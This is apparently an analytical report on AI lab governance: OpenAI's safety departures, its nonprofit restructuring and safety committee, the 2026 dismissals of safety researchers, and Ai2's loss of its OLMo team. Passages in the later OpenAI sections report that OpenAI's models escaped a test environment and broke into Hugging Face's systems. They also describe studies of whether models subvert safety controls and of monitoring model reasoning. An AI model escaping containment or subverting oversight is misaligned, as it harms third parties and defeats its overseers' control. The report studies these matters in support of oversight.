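| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it neared artificial general intelligence |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | 14 May | A new project that mattered to him personally |
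| Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | Mid-May, explained on 17 May | Long disagreement with the leadership over priorities; safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, alignment lead | 5 August | To concentrate on alignment and hands-on work; he denied any lack of support at OpenAI |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | 25 September | Time and space for her "own exploration" |
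| Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | 25 September | To take a break |
| Barret Zoph | Vice-president of research | 25 September | The next phase of his career |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI Readiness | 23 October | More independence and more freedom to publish |
| Lilian Weng | Vice-president for research and safety | 8 November | To try something new after seven years |
| Rosie Campbell | Safety and policy researcher | 30 November | Unsettled by changes over the past year and by the loss of colleagues |

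OpenAI also closed two teams. One was Superalignment, which it had set up in July 2023 under Sutskever and Leike to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Within days of the two men's resignations, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members into other groups. Leike wrote that his researchers had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Schulman took over the alignment work and left OpenAI less than three months later.

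The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do most work as well as people can. OpenAI disbanded the team in October as Brundage left. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. Campbell, who had worked with him, cited the team's closure as one of her reasons for leaving.

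In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after her report. Even without such a promise, someone who still holds shares in a company, or hopes to raise money from its investors, has reason not to criticise it when they leave. A polite farewell is therefore weak evidence that its author was content. Leike's and Kokotajlo's criticisms carry more weight because they had something to lose by making them.

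### Whether the reinstatement kept the researchers

The reinstatement succeeded by headcount, and OpenAI clearly kept its ability to recruit. The company had about 770 employees when they threatened to leave and more than 3,000 two years later, according to Palazzolo and Muppidi's *OpenAI*, a chart of the company's leadership published by The Information.

Retention was much worse among the people who worked on long-term safety. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that about 16 remained. He was a critic who had resigned from the company, and the count depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher. But the departures in the table are consistent with his account, since they include both heads of Superalignment, their successor and the head of AGI Readiness.

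Sutskever, Murati and Campbell all said they had supported Altman's return partly because they feared OpenAI would collapse. All three had left by December 2024, between six months and about a year after his return. Yielding to an exit threat can prevent a joint departure, but staff can still leave individually later.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) argue that the directors' dismissal of Altman "may well have caused, or at least accelerated" the exits of Murati and Sutskever, both of whom started competing companies. On their account, the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, because Altman stayed and the colleagues thought to be most concerned about safety left. The argument is plausible for Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman and would then have to work for him. It is harder to assess for Murati, who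 stayed another ten months in one of the company's most senior jobs.

The reinstatement could have caused the same departures. It removed three of the four directors who had voted against Altman, and it gave the remaining staff reason to doubt that any board could restrain him. Campbell's unease about the new directors' lack of safety experience fits this explanation. A researcher who left because of such doubts might have stayed if the board had not reversed Altman's firing.

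Commercial growth is a third possible explanation for the departures, and it might have driven people out even if the board had never acted. OpenAI was selling products to a fast-growing number of customers and needed computing power to run them, which could explain Leike's complaint. Investors valued the company at $157 billion by October 2024. Long-serving staff could afford to leave, and other investors were eager to fund any laboratories they started. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers had left years before the dismissal, including Anthropic's founders and Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021.

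These explanations are hard to separate because they predict much the same departures in the same months, and each could have strengthened the others. It would help to compare OpenAI's departures in 2024 with those at other fast-growing labs that had kept their chief executives, and to know whether safety researchers left at a higher rate than engineers with similar shareholdings and tenure.

None of this proves that the board should have refused to take Altman back, since OpenAI might then have lost nearly everyone to Microsoft within a week. But the departures do weaken the argument for continuity in another way. That argument assumes that researchers who leave will go to rivals less committed to the mission. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. If OpenAI's mission is to make AGI safe for everyone, rather than to build it at OpenAI, their work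 may have continued to serve that mission, although they could no longer object from inside OpenAI.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

While these people were leaving, OpenAI was preparing to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. In December 2024 it proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on profits. The nonprofit would become a large shareholder without control, and would hire staff to run charitable projects in health care, education and science. According to Fried and Reiter, OpenAI proposed this partly because the Japanese investor SoftBank had made new funding conditional on removing the profit cap.

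OpenAI's *Our structure* also describes the eventual restructuring as a way to raise capital and to "attract and retain the talent needed to advance the mission". The second aim supports the argument for continuity, and it is plausible, because researchers may be hard to keep with capped shares when a rival can pay them in ordinary ones. But ordinary shares give employees stronger financial reasons to resist a cautious board.

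Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun to review the idea on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI published the full plan. Under Delaware law she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charities that hold assets in the state.

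Outsiders pressed both attorneys general. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI told him in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, that the petition "advances serious misconceptions" about the organisation's charitable focus. By then OpenAI had given up the most disputed part of its plan, though it still intended to remove the profit cap. It had announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would keep control of the new corporation, and told employees that it had decided this after talking to civic leaders and the two attorneys general.

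Jennings's office attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object, which gave them leverage that employees, donors and petitioners lacked. They used it to preserve the legal control that the directors had failed to exercise effectively in November 2023.

### Who counts as independent

California signed its terms on 27 October 2025 and Delaware announced its own the next day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC (here "the company"). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. A director qualifies if he or she

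1. is not an employee or a member of management, and
2. has no relationship or interest that could compromise his or her judgment, "in the determination of the PBC Board".

Anyone can check the first part from public information. Altman is the only employee on the board, so the company easily meets it. The second part is broad enough to cover ties to investors, customers or rivals, but the company's own directors decide whether a director has such a tie. The memorandum sets no limit on shareholdings and no threshold for business dealings. The audit, pay and nominating committees must consist entirely of directors who are independent under the same definition.

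Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that grew out of the 2025 open letter, thinks the self-assessment is already a problem. It points to David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY. OpenAI Foundation announced in July 2026 that both men had joined the two boards. Their companies are major OpenAI customers and are profiled on its website. A customer does not obviously want an unsafe product, and may want a reliable one more than an investor does. But a chief executive whose business uses OpenAI's models may prefer that new ones arrive on time, and the definition lets his fellow directors decide whether that preference matters.

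### Appointment and removal

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, but it shares the power to remove them. California's memorandum gives it "the sole power" to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Under the company's charter, as Fried and Reiter explain, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can also remove directors, up to one-third of the board in any twelve-month period.

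Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) describes the same removal power as a vote by two-thirds of all shareholders, which would be harder to reach. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. If votes follow those holdings, the charter rule as Fried and Reiter describe it requires two-thirds of the 74% that the Foundation does not own, or about 49% of all shares. Under the *Statement*'s wording, a removal that the Foundation opposed would require about 67% of all shares, drawn from the same 74%.

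On either reading, removing a director at that point required Microsoft's agreement, because everyone else outside the Foundation held only 47%. Later share sales may have changed this. Fried and Reiter think the power has "little bite", since the Foundation can immediately replace a removed director with someone else it chooses. The campaigners are more worried, because investors could use the power against directors who seem too attached to the mission. The threat of removal may matter more than a vote, since a director who expects Microsoft and others to organise against him may moderate his position even if the Foundation would choose his replacement.

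The Foundation must also give written approval for certain changes, including any amendment to the company's stated mission, a sale of most of its assets and the creation of new shares that carry votes for directors. But its control depends on a special class of shares, Class N, which California's terms allow the Foundation's board to give up. The Foundation must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice, and therefore a chance to object, before consenting to a change of control or to a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors.

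### The safety committee's veto

The strongest protection in the October terms requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing it against other interests as directors of a public benefit corporation normally must. Following this rule does not breach their duties to shareholders, however much money it costs.

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. It reviews how the company develops and releases its models, and can require changes or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Under California's terms, the company must also give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.

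The committee's chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. The current chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He may observe all the company's board and committee meetings, and must receive the same information as its directors. The rule is meant to address a problem from 2023, when the directors depended on executives to tell them what was happening. It applies only to the chair, so other committee members may serve on both boards.

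Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that the veto has some force. Given this testimony, it is too strong to call the nonprofit's control "illusory", as Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen did in October 2025 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). His reason was that there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether the company would have delayed the models anyway. The lack of pushback could also mean that the committee asked only for things that management could easily accept.

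The limits of the veto are also unclear. It rests partly on a September 2024 resolution and a contract between the Foundation and the company, neither of which OpenAI has published. Not For Private Gain's 2026 review found no public sign that the committee, whose members all work part-time, had its own staff to help oversee the company. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as "a grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This may fairly describe who does the daily work, but it is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the company on safety.

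Another difficulty is that the committee can veto only decisions it knows about. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had taken about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. A power to halt releases would not have prevented the harm, which happened during testing. The committee's remit also includes development, but nobody has said publicly whether managers told it about the earlier warning signs.

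### Two boards with mostly the same members

In June 2026 the Foundation had eight directors: Taylor, Altman, Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. All except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and to the safety committee, but he was only a non-voting observer at the company.

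If nobody has left since, the Foundation now has eleven directors, and nine of them also sit on the company's board. The two exceptions are Kolter and Christiano.

The October terms had given OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's version, which asks for at least two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit. Christiano counts if "current" meant anyone in office when the year ended. If it meant someone already in office in October 2025, OpenAI should have moved an existing director off the company's board instead. The looser reading seems more natural, and appointing Christiano also gave the Foundation a director who knows the research first-hand, because he once ran the kind of team that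 OpenAI closed in 2024.

OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance". Two wholly separate boards could disagree about strategy, and the Foundation's directors might know as little about the company as the outside directors did in 2023. A director who attends the company's meetings can more easily notice when its executives are not being frank.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they supervise themselves. The Foundation can dismiss a company director, but this power means little when that director helps to exercise it and most of the others have just voted with him on the company's board. The nine must attend annual training on the duties they owe to each board, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide. If a simple majority decides votes, Kolter and Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, would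 need the support of four of the nine to pass any proposal.

The Foundation also has a financial stake. Its 26% holding was worth about $130 billion at closing, and it will receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement warns that this could lead the nonprofit to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The directors would not profit personally, so their incentive is weaker than an investor's. But they can still sincerely come to believe that whatever raises the share price is good for humanity, because the charity hopes to spend the money on curing diseases.

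Commentators disagree about how much the restructuring weakened the nonprofit. Fried and Reiter think the directors have much the same powers as before, because the people who run the Foundation still control the company and investors still cannot replace them. The campaigners call the result "a significant downgrade" from direct management by the nonprofit. The disagreement is mostly about what to measure. The same people remain in charge, but their duties as company directors now require them to weigh shareholders' profits against the mission, except on safety and security. The campaigners cite lobbying as a decision this could affect.

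### What the terms leave out

None of California's conditions protects research staff. They do not require the company to keep or fund a safety team of any size, consult researchers before closing one, or tell the Foundation when senior researchers resign. No such requirements appear in Delaware's published list of commitments or in the campaigners' point-by-point comparison of the two agreements.

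California's memorandum mentions employees in its preamble, which welcomes the jobs that OpenAI brings to the state, and in a clause that requires the company to lend the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The safety committee could presumably use this clause to borrow researchers to examine a model, but they would still be company employees and would return to managers whose work they had examined.

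The omission is understandable, because an attorney general supervises a charity's purposes and assets, and nobody can order a researcher to stay. But the October terms strengthen the board's legal position without changing the circumstances in which it backed down in 2023. If the Foundation dismissed a popular chief executive, employees could again threaten to leave, and the terms would not give the directors more time, more information about what the staff thought, or a successor the researchers trusted.

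### Who can enforce the mission

The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its promises. California and OpenAI agreed to take disputes to the state court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement without the other's consent. The Foundation's directors must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. He may hire experts, at the Foundation's expense, to review the major changes it must notify him about. Fried and Reiter note that, in principle, the attorneys general could also intervene if the Foundation kept company directors who were acting against the mission.

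Private parties have had less success. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* told both attorneys general that OpenAI had clearly been operating as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023, but the group had to rely on the two officials to act. Elon Musk applied to California to be a relator, a private person whom the attorney general allows to sue on the public's behalf. California refused, as OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) informed the federal court that April.

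Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, pursued his own claims instead. He first sued in 2024, dropped the suit that June, and filed a similar one in August. The second suit went to trial before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in 2026 and failed in May, when the jury found that he had sued too late. The outcome therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose.

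The court also did not have to decide what a nonprofit's directors should do about a chief executive they cannot trust. David Schizer, a former law dean who testified for Musk's side, offered the jury a standard, but he assumed Musk's version of events, so his evidence could not establish that Altman had failed to meet it. A ruling on the merits might have tested both the standard and the facts. Without one, the directors of the OpenAI Foundation have very little judicial guidance on when they should dismiss the company's chief executive, although they have detailed instructions about who may sit on which board.

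## OpenAI, 2026: researchers challenge management

In 2026 OpenAI's researchers twice tried to restrain the company's managers. Employees objected to the political donations of its president, Greg Brockman, and he gave way at the end of September. A week later, three safety researchers the company had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies, asking them to protect the way their former colleagues worked.

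### The campaign over Brockman's donations

Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The group formed in 2025 to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry in the November 2026 midterms. According to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026), it campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI or a moratorium on data centres.

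Some of OpenAI's researchers criticised the group openly, and employees also argued about it in the company's internal Slack messages. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, draws on those messages and begins on 1 June, when Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, showed employees a preview of a blog post on OpenAI's views about AI policy. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, found that OpenAI workers sided with their direct competitor over their own leaders in their political donations. Donations are better evidence of conviction than Slack messages because they cost money, though people who give to campaigns are rarely typical of their colleagues.

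*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman then told staff he had no plans to give the second $25 million, and quotes the phrase "so much of a distraction". This was a fairly narrow concession, because his statement was not a promise, he had already given the first $25 million, and the election was about five weeks away. But the directors probably could not have ordered even this, since the money was his own and neither of OpenAI's boards had any obvious authority over it.

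*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that employees also claim a larger success, which is helping to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson instead credited the company's observations of its own technology, and other sources told Curi that executives were adapting to a public backlash. All three influences pushed in the same direction, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers contributed. It would help to know whether rival companies with quieter staff changed their positions at the same time.

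The researchers had leverage because they were scarce. Competition for the most sought-after had pushed pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. The same argument for continuity had helped to restore a chief executive in 2023, but it now weighed against the president's politics.

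The campaign also complicates the theory that employees with large stakes in a company will favour whichever leader takes the bigger gamble. Some of these researchers were among the best paid in the industry, and they wanted rules that might slow it down. They may have been a minority, though, and the theory could still be right about most of the other employees. According to the dismissed researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition that staff at other labs also supported. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees by late 2025, so fewer than one in seven signed, compared with 97% for the letter demanding Altman's return.

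### Three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The New York Times had reported Brockman's retreat the day before. No public evidence connects the two events.

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Both men also worked on chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can detect what a model is doing by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager who helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

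OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it said that it had dismissed them after an investigation and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not published the findings or said which policies each person broke.

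The researchers replied on 8 October in separate posts and an open letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking the story about one of OpenAI's models that The Information published on 1 September. They say they had no reason to, because the article undermined their attempts to get several companies to agree on limits to models whose reasoning people cannot monitor.

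Their accounts of their own conduct differ:

- Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that OpenAI gave its reason only verbally: the way he had communicated with METR. He answers that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies for such an investigation while he was carrying it out.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account the company had given her access for recruiting, the IT department failed to remove it when she asked, and she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.
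- Balesni was discussing monitorability with other companies. He says that senior people supported the work, that he kept his managers informed, and that he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests as a corporation.

These accounts are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI could have approved of Korbak's contact with METR but objected to something he shared, so "talking to METR was my job" could be true without settling the dispute. Balesni and his managers may have disagreed about which details were sensitive. OpenAI referred to several violations, which suggests it relied on more than the episodes the researchers describe. It may have good reasons not to discuss former employees' conduct in public.

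The researchers have made claims that someone with access to OpenAI's records could check. If Wang asked the IT department to remove her access, there should be a ticket. Balesni's managers can say whether he consulted them, and investigators could compare Korbak's messages with the policies in force when he sent them. OpenAI has offered nothing as specific. Its account may be true, but outsiders have no way to test it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, takes the dismissals as a sign that each lab still controls how much outsiders hear when something goes wrong with its models.

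The researchers' suspicion that the company's norms were changing has some support. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had broken up the team and moved its seven members elsewhere. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, and the heads of safety systems and of ethics had left by mid-August. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* relayed a report that OpenAI had earlier dismissed a safety executive who opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false".

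A more ordinary explanation for the stricter rules is that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and companies usually tighten their handling of confidential information before doing so. Both explanations could be true, and a researcher used to looser practices could break a new rule without meaning any harm.

### What the letter asked for

The three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They did not ask for their jobs back. They asked OpenAI

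1. to keep its public commitment to place outside safety assessors inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR;
2. to avoid developments that would make its models' reasoning harder to monitor; and
3. to reaffirm that employees may raise concerns, and to set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

They also wanted OpenAI to share the letter widely among staff, because they thought the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the sentence that employees had posted in 2023 to get Altman back.

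The three researchers probably chose these addressees because they had little leverage. OpenAI could hardly operate without most of its staff, but it had already removed these three and could manage without them. A court, not an oversight committee, would hear any employment claims they might have.

### What the oversight bodies could do

The Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release, is the most powerful of the three. The published terms do not let it reinstate an employee. It could ask management for the investigation's findings, question both sides, and require proper access for outside assessors before it approves another model. It could block a dismissal only if removing a safety researcher counts as an action relating to safety and security under a contract that OpenAI has not published.

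The same classification would determine whether the company's own directors had to consider only the mission or could also weigh the company's commercial interest in keeping its secrets. The classification is difficult when the alleged misconduct is telling a safety assessor too much.

The researchers did not write to the OpenAI Foundation's full board. That board can replace the company's directors, but doing so over three disputed dismissals would be far out of proportion. More realistically, it could ask the company's board to review the case and tell executives to reconsider, though the two boards have mostly the same members.

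The Safety Advisory Group is an internal body that assesses the risks of OpenAI's models. When OpenAI created it, its recommendations went to the leadership and the board at the same time, and the board could overrule decisions, according to Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*. The group could therefore raise a concern directly with the board, but its job is to assess models, not how managers treat employees. There seems to be no public description of who sits on the Mission Advisory Council or what it can do. The council's name suggests that it can only advise.

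No reply from any of these bodies or the Foundation's board is publicly known, though they may have answered privately or started a review. The committee usually works in private, and the public learned of its earlier requests to delay models only because its chair had to testify.

Paul Christiano had joined the committee three weeks before the dismissals. He wrote in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, a private reply to the letter would count for very little. Christiano has no job at OpenAI to protect, and he is well placed to judge whether Korbak's dealings with METR were normal for such work. But METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, so OpenAI's managers could fairly object if the committee relied on his opinion alone.

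### What had changed by December

The researchers' most specific fear did not come true. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR would be one of four outside organisations working inside the company, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Altman pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers think the access in the pilot falls far short of that. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees, though it praises the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling a separate accord with the White House, which Mowshowitz finds plausible.

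Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with limited access, to study whether models try to subvert safety controls on themselves or their successors. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Apollo's right to explain its limits is valuable because it lets the public learn what an assessor was not allowed to see, without an employee risking their job to disclose it. But these contracts are short, and OpenAI can decline to renew them.

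The pilot partly answers the letter's other requests. OpenAI's protocols cover discussions between its employees and the assessors, and how to resolve disputes, so staff should understand the rules better when dealing with these four organisations. Apollo will also examine whether people could detect the relevant reasoning in a model that was trying to escape control, but this study of monitorability does not commit OpenAI to preserving it.

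The letter probably did little to bring any of this about. Altman's pledge came before the dismissals and followed a similar one by Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already published principles for outside assessors on 22 September, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. The letter may have made it more embarrassing to leave METR out, but there is no evidence that it changed the plan.

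### Whether independence and continuity support each other

In November 2023 the staff's threat to leave defeated a board that was trying to restrain the chief executive, whereas in October 2026 the dismissed researchers wanted overseers to restrain management. Their case also shows that the argument for continuity applies to managers as well as boards, because if scattering researchers damages the mission, it does so whoever causes the departures. By dismissing Korbak and Balesni, OpenAI lost two people who knew the Hugging Face investigation from the inside.

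Board independence and staff continuity could reinforce each other. Outside directors rely on executives for information, but safety researchers often see a problem first. If researchers trust the committee to protect those who raise concerns in good faith, they have a reason to stay and to report problems. The committee would then know more than the executives choose to tell it, and the lab would keep the people who understand the risks.

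That depends on the committee being independent of the staff as well as of management. OpenAI needs to be able to dismiss people who really do leak its secrets, and some researchers would not want to work at a lab that couldn't. If the committee always sided with whoever complained, executives would have good reason to tell it as little as possible. The arrangement would also be of limited use in a dispute like the one in 2023, when most employees sided with the chief executive. Researchers who had reported concerns to the directors might still have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, as Sutskever did.

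The committee could begin to test the idea by reviewing the three dismissals and publishing a short finding without confidential details. A finding against the researchers might be more informative, because if their former colleagues kept bringing concerns to the committee afterwards, it would suggest that they trusted its process and did not simply expect it to take their side.

Over a longer period, OpenAI could count how often the committee hears about a problem from staff before it hears from executives, and compare departures among safety researchers with those among their peers. If protection works, the committee should hear about more problems from staff first, and the gap in departures should shrink. Fewer complaints could mean either that the company had become safer or that people had become afraid to complain. If managers responded to the committee's protection by sharing less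 with the safety teams, the committee's independence would be making the researchers' work harder, and some would probably leave as a result.

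## The Allen Institute for AI, 2026: a lab loses its model-building team

The disputes at OpenAI were public, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) lost the core of its best-known research team in the spring of 2026 without a public quarrel. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in March after months of private talks with the board's chair. By mid-May Microsoft had hired him and at least nine of his former colleagues, including the leading builders of Ai2's open language model, OLMo.

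### The institute, its founder and its money

Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, set up Ai2 in Seattle in 2014 and died in 2018. In its 2024 tax return, which Siviq reproduces, Ai2 describes its mission as AI research and engineering "in service of the common good", together with applications that help humanity and preserve the environment. That mission is broad enough to cover training large language models, building tools for cancer researchers, or both. In an interview that Ai2 (2026) published on 1 May, Peter Clark, who replaced Farhadi as interim chief executive, said that working "in the open" was a critical part of Allen's vision from the beginning. Ai2 publishes OLMo's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, code and evaluation tools, which most leading labs do not do for their models.

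Ai2's *Board of Directors* page listed seven people in May 2024. Jody Allen is Paul Allen's sister and the trustee of his trust. Bill Hilf, the chair, then ran Allen's company, Vale Group (formerly Vulcan). Ana Mari Cauce was president of the University of Washington, where Ed Lazowska was a computer scientist. Hope Cochran and Steve Hall worked for investment firms, and Peter Lee ran Microsoft Research. None of the seven worked for Ai2 or took pay from it, so the board easily passed the usual test of independence from management. Farhadi had joined the board by February 2026.

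Contributions made up at least 99% of Ai2's revenue in every year from 2021 to 2024, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, which collects the institute's tax filings. Ai2's annual spending rose from $44 million to $145 million over that period. Since 2023 it has filed the return for private foundations, a category that generally covers charities dependent on a few donors. Vulcan funded the institute at first, and Allen's estate did later. Its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology (here "the Fund"), a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. The Spokesman-Review reported that the Fund, whose board Jody Allen chairs, had worked quietly for three years before its public launch in August 2025.

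### From private talks to Microsoft

Hilf told the roughly 200 staff on 12 March 2026 that Farhadi was leaving, and Farhadi's last day was 13 March. Hilf then told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that he and Farhadi had been discussing the change for about six months. The chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, was also leaving.

Later that month GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring both of them along with two research leaders, Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo, and Ranjay Krishna, who led Molmo, a family of models that work with images as well as text. Hajishirzi and Krishna had represented Ai2 at Nvidia's annual conference the week before. By 15 May GeekWire had identified six more hires: Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo, Dirk Groeneveld, Pete Walsh, Matt Jordan and Jake Poznanski. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed that they had joined the company's Superintelligence team. Mustafa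 Suleyman ran that team in the spring, but by late August Farhadi was leading it, according to *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026).

An Ai2 spokesperson called these "a small number of departures". That is accurate as a count, since ten of about 200 people left (5%), but it understates the effect on OLMo, where the losses were concentrated.

### Why they left

The public explanations differ in who gave them and how far anyone can check them.

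| Explanation | Who gave it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training the largest models costs too much for a nonprofit | Bill Hilf, the board's chair | On the record |
| Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale | Hilf; Farhadi wrote of building AI "from within a frontier ecosystem" | On the record |
| The Fund is replacing Ai2's overall annual budget with grants for particular proposals | People familiar with the situation | Unnamed sources; the Fund did not confirm it |
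| The Fund will probably favour applications over open foundation models | The same people | Unnamed sources; a later grant is consistent with it |
| Microsoft offered far more computing power | GeekWire's own analysis | Inference, though Hilf's account also points to the spending of large companies |

Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to weigh whether donations were best spent trying to keep up. Ai2's accounts support his point about cost. In 2024 it paid its four largest computing suppliers a total of about $30 million, while frontier companies were spending billions a year.

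But what a lab can afford also depends on what its donors will pay for. GeekWire's unnamed sources may have been describing the same decision as Hilf, from the donor's side. The board doubted that model-building was the best use of charitable money, and the institute's largest donor seems to have agreed. Since Jody Allen sits on both the institute's board and the donor's, outsiders can't easily tell which of them had doubts first.

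The change from an annual budget to project proposals would matter even if the total amount stayed the same, because it shifts much of the choice of which models to train from the lab's leaders to the donor. This is a less overt form of funder control than Microsoft's in 2023. Hilf said that all of Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded when Farhadi left, so a shortage that year cannot explain the departures. An expected shortage in later years could, because researchers who want to build several generations of a model need to know that the later ones will be funded.

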